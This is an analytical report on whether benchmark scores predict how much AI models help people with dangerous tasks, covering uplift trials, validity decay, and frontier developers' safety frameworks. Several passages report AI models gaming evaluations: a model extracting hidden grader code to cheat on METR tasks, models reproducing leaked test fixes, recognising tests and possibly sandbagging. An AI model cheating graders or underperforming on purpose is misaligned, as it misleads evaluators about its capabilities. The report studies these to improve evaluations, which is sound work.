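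Expert forecasts can serve as a prior, a starting estimate that the trial then updates, and the result depends on how much the experts are trusted. Before the 2025 trial, the median forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues implied that models would multiply completion by about 2.3. The trial found 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The combined estimate is 1.5 if the forecast is treated as accurate to within a factor of about 2.7 either way, and 1.06 if the factor is seven. The forecasters did badly on their one test so far, which favours the looser prior. Their revised forecasts for a 2026 trial already take the 2025 result into account, so anyone who uses these as a prior must leave the 2025 trial out of the anchors.

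The least expensive way to improve the estimate is to choose carefully which models to test. The standard error of the slope shrinks as scores spread out. If the relation is a straight line, anchors at 30%, 50% and 70% give a slope ten times as precise as anchors at 48%, 50% and 52%. But the relation may not be straight. SecureBio warns that usefulness can jump once models pass some unknown level, as happened with coding agents. Anchors on both sides of the score that triggers a decision guard against this better than a cluster above it. The lower anchor matters most for inability arguments, because it tests whether a low-scoring model really gives little help. Developers rarely study old, weak models, but open-weight ones remain available and don't change during a trial.

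### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio proposes using uplift trials to find "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an easily measured immune response, such as an antibody level, that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine prevents disease. They can then assess a modified vaccine with blood tests instead of waiting for people to fall ill.

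Under the proposal, researchers would record in detail how participants use models during a trial, then match the failures and the AI-assisted successes to benchmark tasks about the same methods. If one model led people into a common mistake and another helped them avoid it, the benchmark should show the same difference. The difference between two models' scores should also match the difference in how much they help overall. SecureBio hopes that a few good trials could then be the basis for a much larger programme of cheap tests, run on every model, including before release.

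Predictive validity is somewhat harder to estimate for AI tests than the vaccine comparison suggests. Every vaccinated person has an antibody level and either catches the disease or doesn't, so one large trial can pair thousands of antibody levels with outcomes. A benchmark yields only one score per model. The closest equivalent of an antibody level would be a mark for each participant's transcript, such as whether the model gave correct advice at each decisive step. Even vaccine researchers struggle when infections are rare. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* adapts the Prentice criteria to highly effective vaccines, which leave few infections to study among the vaccinated. A laboratory trial that only nine people complete also provides too few events.

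As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an estimated correlate of uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression but don't fit it. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues covers part of the first step, but it is still unknown whether models that choose the right DNA fragments more often also help novices more. A reader who replied to SecureBio's post expected that linking a corrected answer to a changed outcome would require many assumptions, and that qualitative case studies might be the most realistic result.

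### A design for three anchor studies

Suppose a developer wants to know how low a virology score has to be to rule out an uplift of 15 percentage points, and can afford three studies. Each study measures whether participants with a year or two of laboratory experience assemble two DNA rings correctly. About 30% would succeed without AI.

1. Choose three fixed models that score about 30%, 45% and 60% on the proxy, preferably from different companies, and remove their safeguards.
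2. In each study, randomly assign 200 people to one model and 200 to the internet alone. Use the same tasks, training and blinded assessors throughout.
3. Mark every transcript for correct advice at the decisive steps, to look for correlates of uplift.
4. Run the studies of the weakest and strongest models first. Before the third begins, publish a forecast of its result and the rule for setting the rule-out score.
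5. Publish the proxy scores of the exact versions tested along with the results. Manyara and colleagues make a similar request of medical trials, asking researchers to collect the true outcome where they can so that others can check the surrogate later.

This takes 1,200 people. At the 2025 trial's average cost per participant, the total would be about $15 million, although a single shorter task and shared fixed costs should reduce that considerably.

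Suppose the three studies find uplifts of 2, 8 and 20 points, in order of the models' scores, each with a standard error of about 4.7 points. The first and last results predict 11 points for the middle model, which is close to the 8 observed. But this was an easy test to pass, because sampling error alone would have made any result from about 0 to 22 points consistent with the forecast.

On the fitted line, uplift rises 0.6 points for each point of proxy score (95% interval 0.2 to 1.0, counting sampling error only) and reaches 15 points at a score of 53%. The rule-out score in the table is the highest score at which a model's true uplift has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 15 points. It is lower than 53%, and how much lower depends on $\tau$, the standard deviation of true uplift among models with the same proxy score.

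| Assumed $\tau$ | Highest score that rules out 15 points of uplift |
|---|---|
| 2 points | About 43% |
| 5 points | About 33% |
| 10 points | None |

Three anchors are too few to estimate $\tau$, because a line fitted to three points leaves only one degree of freedom. With $\tau$ at 5 points, even unlimited participants in all three studies would raise the rule-out score only from 33% to about 37%. A better use of the money would be to study a fourth model, from another company, with the same score as one of the first three. The developer could also test ten or more models on the planning part of the task, using only computers, and take the scatter in those results as a first guess at $\tau$. That guess would probably be too low, because laboratory work gives models more ways to differ.

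## Rechecking a proxy when models and training change

A line fitted to a few anchor studies describes the models in those studies as the participants used them. The next model may be trained differently, run in different software and have more experienced users. Such changes can weaken or shift the relation between a proxy and its criterion, which is called *validity decay*. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) separates random noise in a test score from systematic bias. More noise widens the range of real abilities that fit a given score. A change in bias moves the whole range in one direction, which is harder to notice because the scores look as consistent as before.

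A score that overstates real capability leads to false alarms, while one that understates it can make a dangerous model look safe. Most published evidence that proxies decay shows only that scores changed for reasons other than capability. Direct measurements of a change in how scores relate to realistic outcomes are much rarer.

### Two audits of coding tests

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem coding benchmark whose patches METR had asked maintainers to review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes errors in both directions. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently and found that at least 59.4% had tests or descriptions so faulty that even the best programmer would struggle to pass. One test, for example, required a function name that the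 problem never mentioned. These 82 or so problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that couldn't guess such details would score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

The benchmark's problems had also leaked into training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fixes or exact problem details for some tasks. A model that can reproduce the original fix can supply the function name that the task doesn't mention, so it passes tests that reject other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which adds six points to its score on the full benchmark. OpenAI doesn't say how many it solved from memory.

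OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Engineers judged 249 of the problems (34%) to be broken, and AI agents supervised by humans flagged 200 (27%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

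These counts imply that the top score was partly unearned. By the engineers' count, a model that passed every sound problem and nothing else would score 66%, so at least 14 points of the 80.3% came from problems they considered broken. Tests that let incomplete work pass could explain about nine of those points. A model would have had to guess or remember unstated requirements to get the rest, unless the engineers mistook some sound problems for broken ones.

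### Other changes that make scores too high

Developers often look for leaked test items by searching training data for matching text. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which reviews earlier work on leakage, notes that these searches miss paraphrased items and that items can also enter the training data through datasets derived from a benchmark.

Training on similar tasks can raise a score without any leak. This is a problem only if the score rises faster than the real ability, so the score alone can't reveal it. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) suggests how much training emphasis can matter. It compares 34 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Each extra point on coding went with 1.15 extra points on science for Google's models, but only 0.23 for DeepSeek's. Over four releases, DeepSeek's science scores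 went from 11.2 points above the overall trend to 4.7 points below it. The developers reported most of these scores themselves, and there were only four to ten models per company. Still, a relation fitted to one company's models could easily fail for another's, or for the same company's next release.

A model can also cheat by exploiting the program that grades it. METR (2026) found this in June when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

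| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success credits the model with solving a problem it avoided. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

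For a safety decision, evaluators should calculate the score twice, counting cheating first as success and then as failure. If both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, how they count cheating doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, they need to close the loophole and run the task again. They should also examine cheating in hacking tests separately, since breaking into the grader may itself demonstrate the skill that worries people.

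No standard correction for cheating will work, because models cheat at different rates. The Decoder reports that rates in AISI's cyber tests ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link with capability and thought training methods mattered a lot. By contrast, NIST, the US standards agency, cites a study by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. That study used tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, which may explain the difference.

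Cheating doesn't always change a score much. When NIST reviewed its own logs of the capture-the-flag benchmark Cybench, it found that at least 0.3% of attempts had succeeded through cheating. NIST identified three cases where GPT-5 used a solution from the internet, one where o3 did, and none among nine other models.

### Changes that make scores too low

A harness, the software that connects a model to a test, determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that is the same for every company's models and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, far above its best result in the common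 one.

An older model had shown the same problem. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the common harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its products, so the lower score came from a different set-up from the one its customers had.

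A weak harness understates what users can get from a model, but switching harnesses between generations exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many people, including its own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the common harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The long agentic tasks used in cyber and biology evaluations depend on memory in the same way as these games, though the games don't test dangerous capability.

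A model that recognises a test may hold back. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 2.0% of the early version's responses and 20.6% of the late version's. OpenAI later found that related reasoning had increased during capability training in o3 and newer models.

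Both results come from research on model behaviour, and neither shows that a capability score fell. Apollo Research found that o3 took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was being tested. A model that recognises a hacking or virology test could likewise do worse on purpose, or it could try as hard as ever. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of six open-weight models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, and could do so in all six. Given one prompt of each kind, the method would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

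A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if it would be equally suspicious in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore uses records of real deployments to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A request for help with a pathogen may look like a test wherever it appears, but obviously artificial file names in a simulated network raise suspicion only in the laboratory, where evaluators can fix them.

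Finally, people can get more out of the same model as they gain practice. Uplift then rises while the model's score stays the same, so predictions based on the earlier relation between score and uplift are too low. No one seems to have measured this effect for dangerous tasks. Practice may have contributed to the apparent improvement among developers who took part in both of METR's coding trials, but they also had better models the second time.

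### When a test runs out of room

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the leading models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. In Amin's data, the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their science scores spanned 9.1 points.

When a test is saturated, models score so close to the maximum that further improvement barely changes their scores. Suppose uplift has been rising by three points for every ten points of score. If a new model raises the score from 96% to 98%, a developer would predict less than one point of additional uplift, however much better the model is. The developer can still use a saturated test to identify weak models, which helps in ruling out dangerous capabilities, but can't use it to decide how much protection the strongest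 models need.

### Has the relation itself changed?

METR's review of AI-written patches is one of the few studies that measured both a score and a realistic outcome for successive models. The gap between passing the automated tests and satisfying a maintainer widened by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. METR calls this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at release, the gap widened by only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects it narrowed.

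The gap between test passes and maintainer approvals can widen even if the relation between them stays the same. The models' pass rate rose by about 28 points a year, by a rough calculation from METR's counts. On average, maintainers approved about 57% as many patches as the tests did, after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. If that percentage had stayed constant, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year because more patches were passing. The observed widening was slightly smaller, so there is no sign in these data that a passing patch became less likely to satisfy a maintainer, although five models are too few to rule it out.

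Indirect evidence is mixed. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined how closely scores on four general benchmarks correlate. A single common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. If that is right, a model's score on one test is now a weaker guide to its other abilities. But the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as descriptive.

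Amin's relation between coding and science scores, on the other hand, seemed to hold for newer models. Amin finalized it in March 2026, and five models released afterwards fell inside its 95% prediction interval. However, that interval extends 16 points either way. Even if the true relation had shifted by eight points, there would have been about a 40% chance of all five falling inside it. A relation between two benchmarks also doesn't directly measure uplift.

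### An example of a relation that fails

Suppose three models from 2025 scored 30%, 40% and 50% on a virology test and raised novices' success at a laboratory task by 3, 6 and 9 percentage points. The points lie exactly on a line:

$$\text{uplift}=0.3\times\text{score}-6$$

The developer tolerates up to 15 points of uplift. In 2027 a new model scores 55%. The line predicts 10.5 points of uplift, so the developer releases the model without extra protections.

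Since then, training on similar questions has added ten points to the score without making the model more useful. The new model also asks novices for missing details and checks its own answers, and the novices are more practised. Together, these latter changes add eight points of uplift at any given level of knowledge. The true uplift is therefore $0.3\times45-6+8=15.5$ points, just above the limit.

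| Basis for the estimate | Score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old line, published questions | 55% | 10.5 points |
| Old line, new unpublished questions | 45% | 7.5 points |
| What novices actually gain | – | 15.5 points |

In the middle row, evaluators who discovered and corrected the inflated score would make their forecast worse, because the inflation had been offsetting part of an error in the other direction. Removing leaked items from a test improves the measurement of knowledge, but it can make a risk estimate less cautious unless someone also checks what users now gain.

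A small repeat trial probably couldn't show that the line had shifted. With 200 people in each group and 30% succeeding without AI, the 95% interval for the new model's uplift would run from about 6 to 25 points, which includes both forecasts. The trial would show, however, that the developer could no longer rule out an uplift of 15 points. It is therefore sensible to let a validation lapse unless new evidence renews it, because waiting for proof that it has failed could take several more trials.

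### A procedure for rechecking

Some changes should trigger a recheck before the next release:

- a new base model, or training aimed at tasks like those in the test;
- a score above that of the strongest model in the anchor studies;
- a new harness, new tools or a much larger token budget, in the test or in the product;
- much more cheating or test recognition than in the anchor models;
- an audit that finds faulty or leaked items;
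- signs that users have learned to work differently, for instance by uploading photographs of failed experiments.

The recheck can begin with the cheapest steps and stop early if they show that the old relation no longer applies.

1. **Run the old and new tests on the same models.** These should include the models from the anchor studies, since they are the only ones with known outcomes, and all should use the same harness. SecureBio argues that overlapping tests can provide an unbroken chain of measurements even as individual tests saturate. SecureBio's dashboard already covers more than three years of models.
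2. **Write new items and keep them private.** If older models do equally well on old and new items but the latest model does ten points worse on the new ones, leakage or narrow training probably explains the difference. With 100 new items the margin of error is about ten points, so a smaller difference could be chance. *BAITBENCH* points out that repeated use of the same private set can also leak information, which means these items need replacing too.
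3. **Read the transcripts.** Reviewers should look for cheating, refusals and signs that the model recognised the test. NIST found that its AI-assisted review became more reliable when the system had the intended solutions, and suggests sharing those solutions only on request.
4. **Repeat a small part of the anchor study.** The cheapest useful part is a step where many people failed before and that needs only a computer, such as choosing DNA fragments.
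5. **Set a new expiry date, and record which changes would end the validation sooner.**

For the first step, a simple way to convert scores is to match the two tests' averages and spreads across the shared models. If the old test has mean $\mu_X$ and standard deviation $\sigma_X$, and the new one has $\mu_Y$ and $\sigma_Y$, an old score $x$ corresponds to

$$y=\mu_Y+\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X)$$

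Suppose the shared models average 50% on the old test, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and 30% on the new one, with a standard deviation of 12. A rule-out score of 43% on the old test then converts to 19.5% on the new one, which is the same number of standard deviations below the average. This conversion assumes that both tests measure the same ability. Each time a test is replaced, the conversion also adds error. If each conversion has an independent uncertainty of four points, four conversions in a row have a combined uncertainty of eight.

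A replacement needs its own audit before anyone relies on it, as OpenAI learned with SWE-bench Pro. AI agents now make such audits cheaper, but they found 49 fewer broken problems than the engineers did, so some human review is still worth paying for.

### Expiry dates for positive and null results

When a validation should expire depends on what it supports, because a ranking can remain useful after a cut-off has gone out of date. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, used questions chosen to be moderately difficult for models available on 24 August 2026. Seven weeks later, only 29 of 108 models scored within the intended range, and the best scored 91.6%, but the test still separated models across a 91-point range.

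Older test questions are worse at predicting a model's performance on new ones, even when the model stays the same. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) grouped test data by year and found that a model's score on the latest year's data best predicted its score on the next year's, with errors growing as the data aged. This supports giving proxy tests regular expiry dates, although it doesn't show how long a proxy's scores stay related to uplift.

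A developer can set an outer limit on how long a validation lasts by estimating when new models will score higher than every model in the anchor studies. SecureBio scored o3 at 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test and GPT-5.5, about a year later, at 52%. If scores keep rising by eight points a year, a validation whose highest-scoring anchor model is four points above today's best model would last at most six months. A change in training could invalidate it sooner.

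Positive results should stay valid for longer, if stronger successors give at least as much uplift. The reader who commented on SecureBio's post noted that the question is then whether the successors' safeguards hold. The expectation that uplift will persist is a good reason not to delay protections while waiting for another trial. It is less useful for estimating the size of the uplift, which a developer needs to know when a higher threshold requires stricter protections. It also assumes that the successor is stronger at the relevant task, but Amin's data include releases whose science scores were well below what was usual for their company's models at the same level of coding. A positive result that arose by chance could also lead to unnecessary restrictions on every later model, so surprising positive results are worth retesting.

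A null result limits uplift only for the model and users in the trial. If the upper limit of its interval is $U$, and each new generation could add up to $g$ points, the limit after $k$ generations is $U+kg$. In the Active Site trial, $U$ was about seven percentage points for the core tasks. Nobody has measured $g$, but if it were four, the result would rule out more than 15 points of uplift for the next two generations but not for the third. Even without a new model, the original limit can stop holding as users become more practised than the trial's participants were.

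## Deciding how much an unvalidated proxy should count

Most proxies have never been tested in an anchor study, and older validations go out of date. Developers and regulators still have to act on the scores, so they need a way to decide how much weight to give a low score when nobody has checked what it predicts.

### Adding doubt about the link to the calculation

Bayes' rule can convert a low score into a probability of danger only if the test's error rates are known. An unvalidated test's error rates are unknown, so the calculation also needs $v$, the probability that the score is linked to danger at all.

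Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test. If the link holds, dangerous models score low 10% of the time and harmless ones 90% of the time. If the link doesn't hold, the test measures something irrelevant, and both kinds score low 60% of the time. With a prior probability of $p$, the probability that a low-scoring model is dangerous is

$$\frac{p\,[0.1v+0.6(1-v)]}{p\,[0.1v+0.6(1-v)]+(1-p)\,[0.9v+0.6(1-v)]}$$

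If the link between the proxy and the danger is certain, a low score reduces the probability of danger from 10% to 1.2%. With 50% confidence in the link, the probability falls only to 4.9%, and with no confidence it stays at 10%.

The 4.9% is a weighted average of 1.2%, which applies if the test is valid, and 10%, which applies if it isn't. Most models in the example are harmless, so a valid test gives a low score more often (82% of the time) than an invalid one (60%). The low score therefore raises confidence that the test is valid from 50% to 58%, and $0.58\times1.2\%+0.42\times10\%$ is about 4.9%. That extra confidence is fragile because it comes only from the score matching what the developer already believed.

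All these inputs are illustrative. The table shows how the result changes with the prior and with confidence in the link.

| Chance of danger before the test | Link certain | 80% confidence | 50% confidence | No confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 10% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 9.3% | 16.7% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% | 19.2% | 31.8% | 50% |

How often an invalid test gives low scores matters less. With 50% confidence that the test is valid, a low score reduces a 10% prior to 3.6% if invalid tests give low scores 30% of the time, and to 5.8% if they do so 90% of the time.

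The example may be too optimistic in assuming that an invalid test is uninformative. A capable model might recognise the test and deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Suppose that when the link fails, dangerous models score low 90% of the time and harmless models 60% of the time. With 50% confidence in the link, a low score then reduces the chance of danger from 10% to 6.9%. With 20% confidence, a low score raises it to 11%. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests two responses to sandbagging: find a way to elicit the model's full ability, or use a conservative upper bound on what it would have scored.

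A single test can also need several values of $v$, because its validity depends on the claim it is used to support. Someone might be fairly confident that a model with a low virology score can't troubleshoot experiments as well as an expert, but much less confident that it can't help a novice in a laboratory.

### Why more tests of the same kind hardly help

Running more tests may not resolve this doubt, because the tests may share the same assumption. Ten sets of written virology questions, for example, may all depend on the assumption that a model must do well on such questions to be useful at a laboratory bench. If that assumption is wrong, low scores on all ten would not rule out that the model is useful there.

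The table starts from the same 10% prior and 50% confidence, and assumes that the model scores low on every test.

| Number of tests | Each test has its own, independent link | All tests share one link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.3% |

The last column assumes that the tests stand or fall together. If the link fails, they all give the same result, which is low 60% of the time. If it holds, a harmless model scores low on all of them 90% of the time. Extra tests can then only reduce the chance that a dangerous model gets through a valid set. Even if that chance falls to zero, the probability of danger is

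$$\frac{0.1\times0.5\times0.6}{0.1\times0.5\times0.6+0.9\times(0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6)}\approx4.3\%$$

Under these assumptions, more tests cannot bring the probability lower. Raising confidence in the link from 50% to 80% would lower it further, because a single low score would then reduce it to 2.6%.

Tests that share a flaw don't have to agree perfectly. If their results were independent whenever the link failed, five low scores would leave only 0.9%, because five meaningless tests would all come out low just 8% of the time. But results from different question sets probably aren't independent. Krakauer found that a single common factor explained most of the variation in four general benchmarks, so a model that does badly on one question set will tend to do badly on the next, whether or not either set is related to danger.

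The problem arises whenever someone combines results into one figure. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes how evaluators estimate a probability for each task and then combine these into an overall probability that the model has a capability. If they multiply the estimates as though the tasks were independent, they will be overconfident, as in the middle column of the table. Evaluators can guard against this by writing down what would make each test misleading and counting the different reasons instead of the tests. A question set and a trial with novices can both be wrong, but usually for different reasons, so low results from both are stronger evidence than low results from two question sets.

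### Policies for an unvalidated score

The simplest policy is to disregard the score. In the example, a decision-maker who disregards a low score acts on a 10% chance of danger when the evidence supports 4.9%. Disregarding a high score is worse because, at 50% confidence in the link, a high score raises the chance of danger from 10% to 22%, which could easily justify protections.

Using the score only to raise an alarm avoids that mistake. A high score leads to protections or further investigation, and a low score doesn't count as evidence that the model is safe. This suits tests that are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. But the policy only makes a difference if the company needs some other reason to release a model without protections. If it releases every model that doesn't trigger an alarm without protections, a low score has the same consequence as it would under an inability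 argument.

A safety margin sets the cut-off below the score at which danger is expected to begin. It protects well against noise and weak prompting, but poorly against a test that measures the wrong thing. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a stricter cut-off reduces the share of dangerous models that score low on a valid test from 10% to 2%, and the share of harmless ones from 90% to 70%. On an invalid test, it reduces the share of either kind from 60% to 40%. If the test is certain to be valid, the chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous falls from 1.2% to 0.3%. If we are only 50% confident that the test is valid, that chance falls only from 4.9% to 4.1%, and the share of harmless models that fail to score low rises from 25% to 45%.

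Another option is to assume that the capability is present and apply the protections. In the example, this is a mistake for nine models in ten, and the filters can block legitimate researchers' questions. This option is easiest for a company that has already built the protections for an earlier model. A company that wants to publish its model's weights may have to withhold the model entirely, because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards.

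Finally, a decision-maker can accept the score provisionally and set a deadline for validating it. Accelerated approval in medicine is a precedent. The US drug regulator can approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then normally run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the regulator can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. An AI developer could likewise release a low-scoring model on condition that an anchor study produces results within, say, six months, and agree in advance which results would trigger protections.

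Copying this arrangement is difficult for two reasons. The release has to be reversible, which rules out published weights. The possible harm is also much greater. SecureBio contrasts biological risk with drug approval, where it considers the harm from a false negative limited. A study that reports in month six can't undo a catastrophe in month three. Provisional acceptance therefore makes most sense when the remaining probability of danger is already low and the protections are ready to switch on. They should switch on automatically if the deadline passes without a result, because otherwise a developer that expects bad news has a reason to let the study run late.

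### What developers' frameworks require

In practice, developers combine several of these approaches. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most developers' policies set capability thresholds and compare them with evaluation results. Nine of the policies also specify how often to evaluate.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to accepting low scores without validation. The company's Safety Advisory Group may "recommend no further action" based on low automated scores alone, even if nobody has compared the cut-offs with a realistic outcome.

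The framework aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flagged models that have really crossed a threshold, and recall is the share of models past the threshold that the test flags. Recall matters more for an inability argument, but estimating either requires models whose true status is known from better evidence, and that evidence is missing. The framework also tracks a risk only if OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm, so it assumes a link between score and harm before any testing starts.

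OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. It calls for safety margins and a record of foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the case for release. It also says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. Both companies assumed that a capability was present when the evidence was ambiguous, which is different from distrusting clearly low scores.

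Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) relies on a buffer. Google sets "alert thresholds" intended to flag a model before it reaches a critical capability level, and can adjust them or test more often if progress speeds up. The buffer mainly allows for how much models might improve between assessments, and does little to address the possibility that the evaluations measure the wrong thing. The framework also builds an inability argument into its rules by treating a model that reaches none of Google's capability levels as an acceptable risk, because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm.

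Google makes an exception for AI research. It doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does, so it may use evidence of how much its own research has sped up, alongside test scores. This partly replaces the proxy with direct evidence of the outcome it is meant to predict, which isn't possible for biological weapons.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research institute GovAI, the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. In the July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it can't yet specify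 in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety and commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

This approach avoids treating one unvalidated cut-off as decisive, but it gives outsiders less to check. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Its policy requires outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company requests it, or if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research. Each Risk Report must revisit earlier decisions about internal use in light of new information. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to score its past judgements about capability against the results of later trials, although it could learn how far to trust the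 next judgement this way with little work.

### The European code and safety-case templates

European rules address validity more directly. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) pointed out that no standards existed to ensure the quality of the evaluations that the EU's AI Act requires, and proposed standards for internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collected practices for meeting the first three, including suggestions for benchmarks and uplift studies.

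The European Commission's code of practice, which developers can follow to comply with the Act, names the same three. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* defines external validity as calibration good enough for results to serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". This is close to predictive validity, but a developer may demonstrate external validity by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. A developer could do this thoroughly without comparing any score with an outcome.

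Some of the code's other provisions pull in different directions:

- Developers may run lighter tests during a model's life, such as automated ones, that don't have to meet the validity standard. The standard applies to the full assessment, which developers must carry out at least before putting a model on the market.
- The code lists uplift studies as one possible method but doesn't require them. It gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, about half as long as the sessions of the Active Site trial took.
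- The safety margin must allow for weak elicitation and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer can't say much about the second without a record of past predictions and results, so this clause is the strongest reason in the code to collect one.

The code also has a rule for reusing earlier assessments. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer can then skip some duties, including outside evaluation. A proxy needs to be less informative for this purpose than for an ordinary rule-out, because the scores only have to rank two models correctly. The comparison can still be wrong if the new model is better at something the benchmarks miss, such as asking a novice for missing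 details. The code partly addresses this by also requiring that the models have no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model may be the weaker part. It can be a model that has been through the full assessment. It can also be one that went on sale before the code was published, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. In that case, the new model is cleared by comparison with a model that may never have been rigorously tested. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the duties it skipped. This is the closest the code comes to setting a deadline for validation, although it applies only after something has gone wrong.

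Published templates for safety cases state the doubtful assumption most openly. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a standard inability argument in which a red team lists ways to cause harm, then designs proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them could not cause the harm. The argument also requires that the model fail the tasks even after fine-tuning on them, that it remain unable to do them while deployed, and that the red team be about as good as real users and AI systems at thinking of ways to cause harm. A test score is evidence only about whether the model fails the tasks, so the other premises need separate support.

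The template by Goemans and colleagues also has a space for developers to explain why their tasks and tests are good enough evidence. A regulator that adopted the template could refuse a case that left this space blank. But the template can't set how good the explanation has to be, so a confident paragraph from an expert would meet the requirement as well as results from a trial.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that inability arguments will matter less over time, because models will eventually cross the thresholds and developers will have to argue instead that their safeguards work. That has already happened for some of the strongest models. The remaining doubtful rule-outs concern weaker models, including open-weight ones, and the higher thresholds that the strongest models haven't yet reached.

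### The case for using unchecked scores, and the case against

SecureBio, which builds such tests, argues that people who dismiss them entirely are demanding evidence that the field can't afford and can't produce as fast as companies release models. Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks, which SecureBio says critics rarely consider. It compares the tests to cell experiments in drug development, which provide weaker evidence than a clinical trial but stronger evidence than reasoning from first principles.

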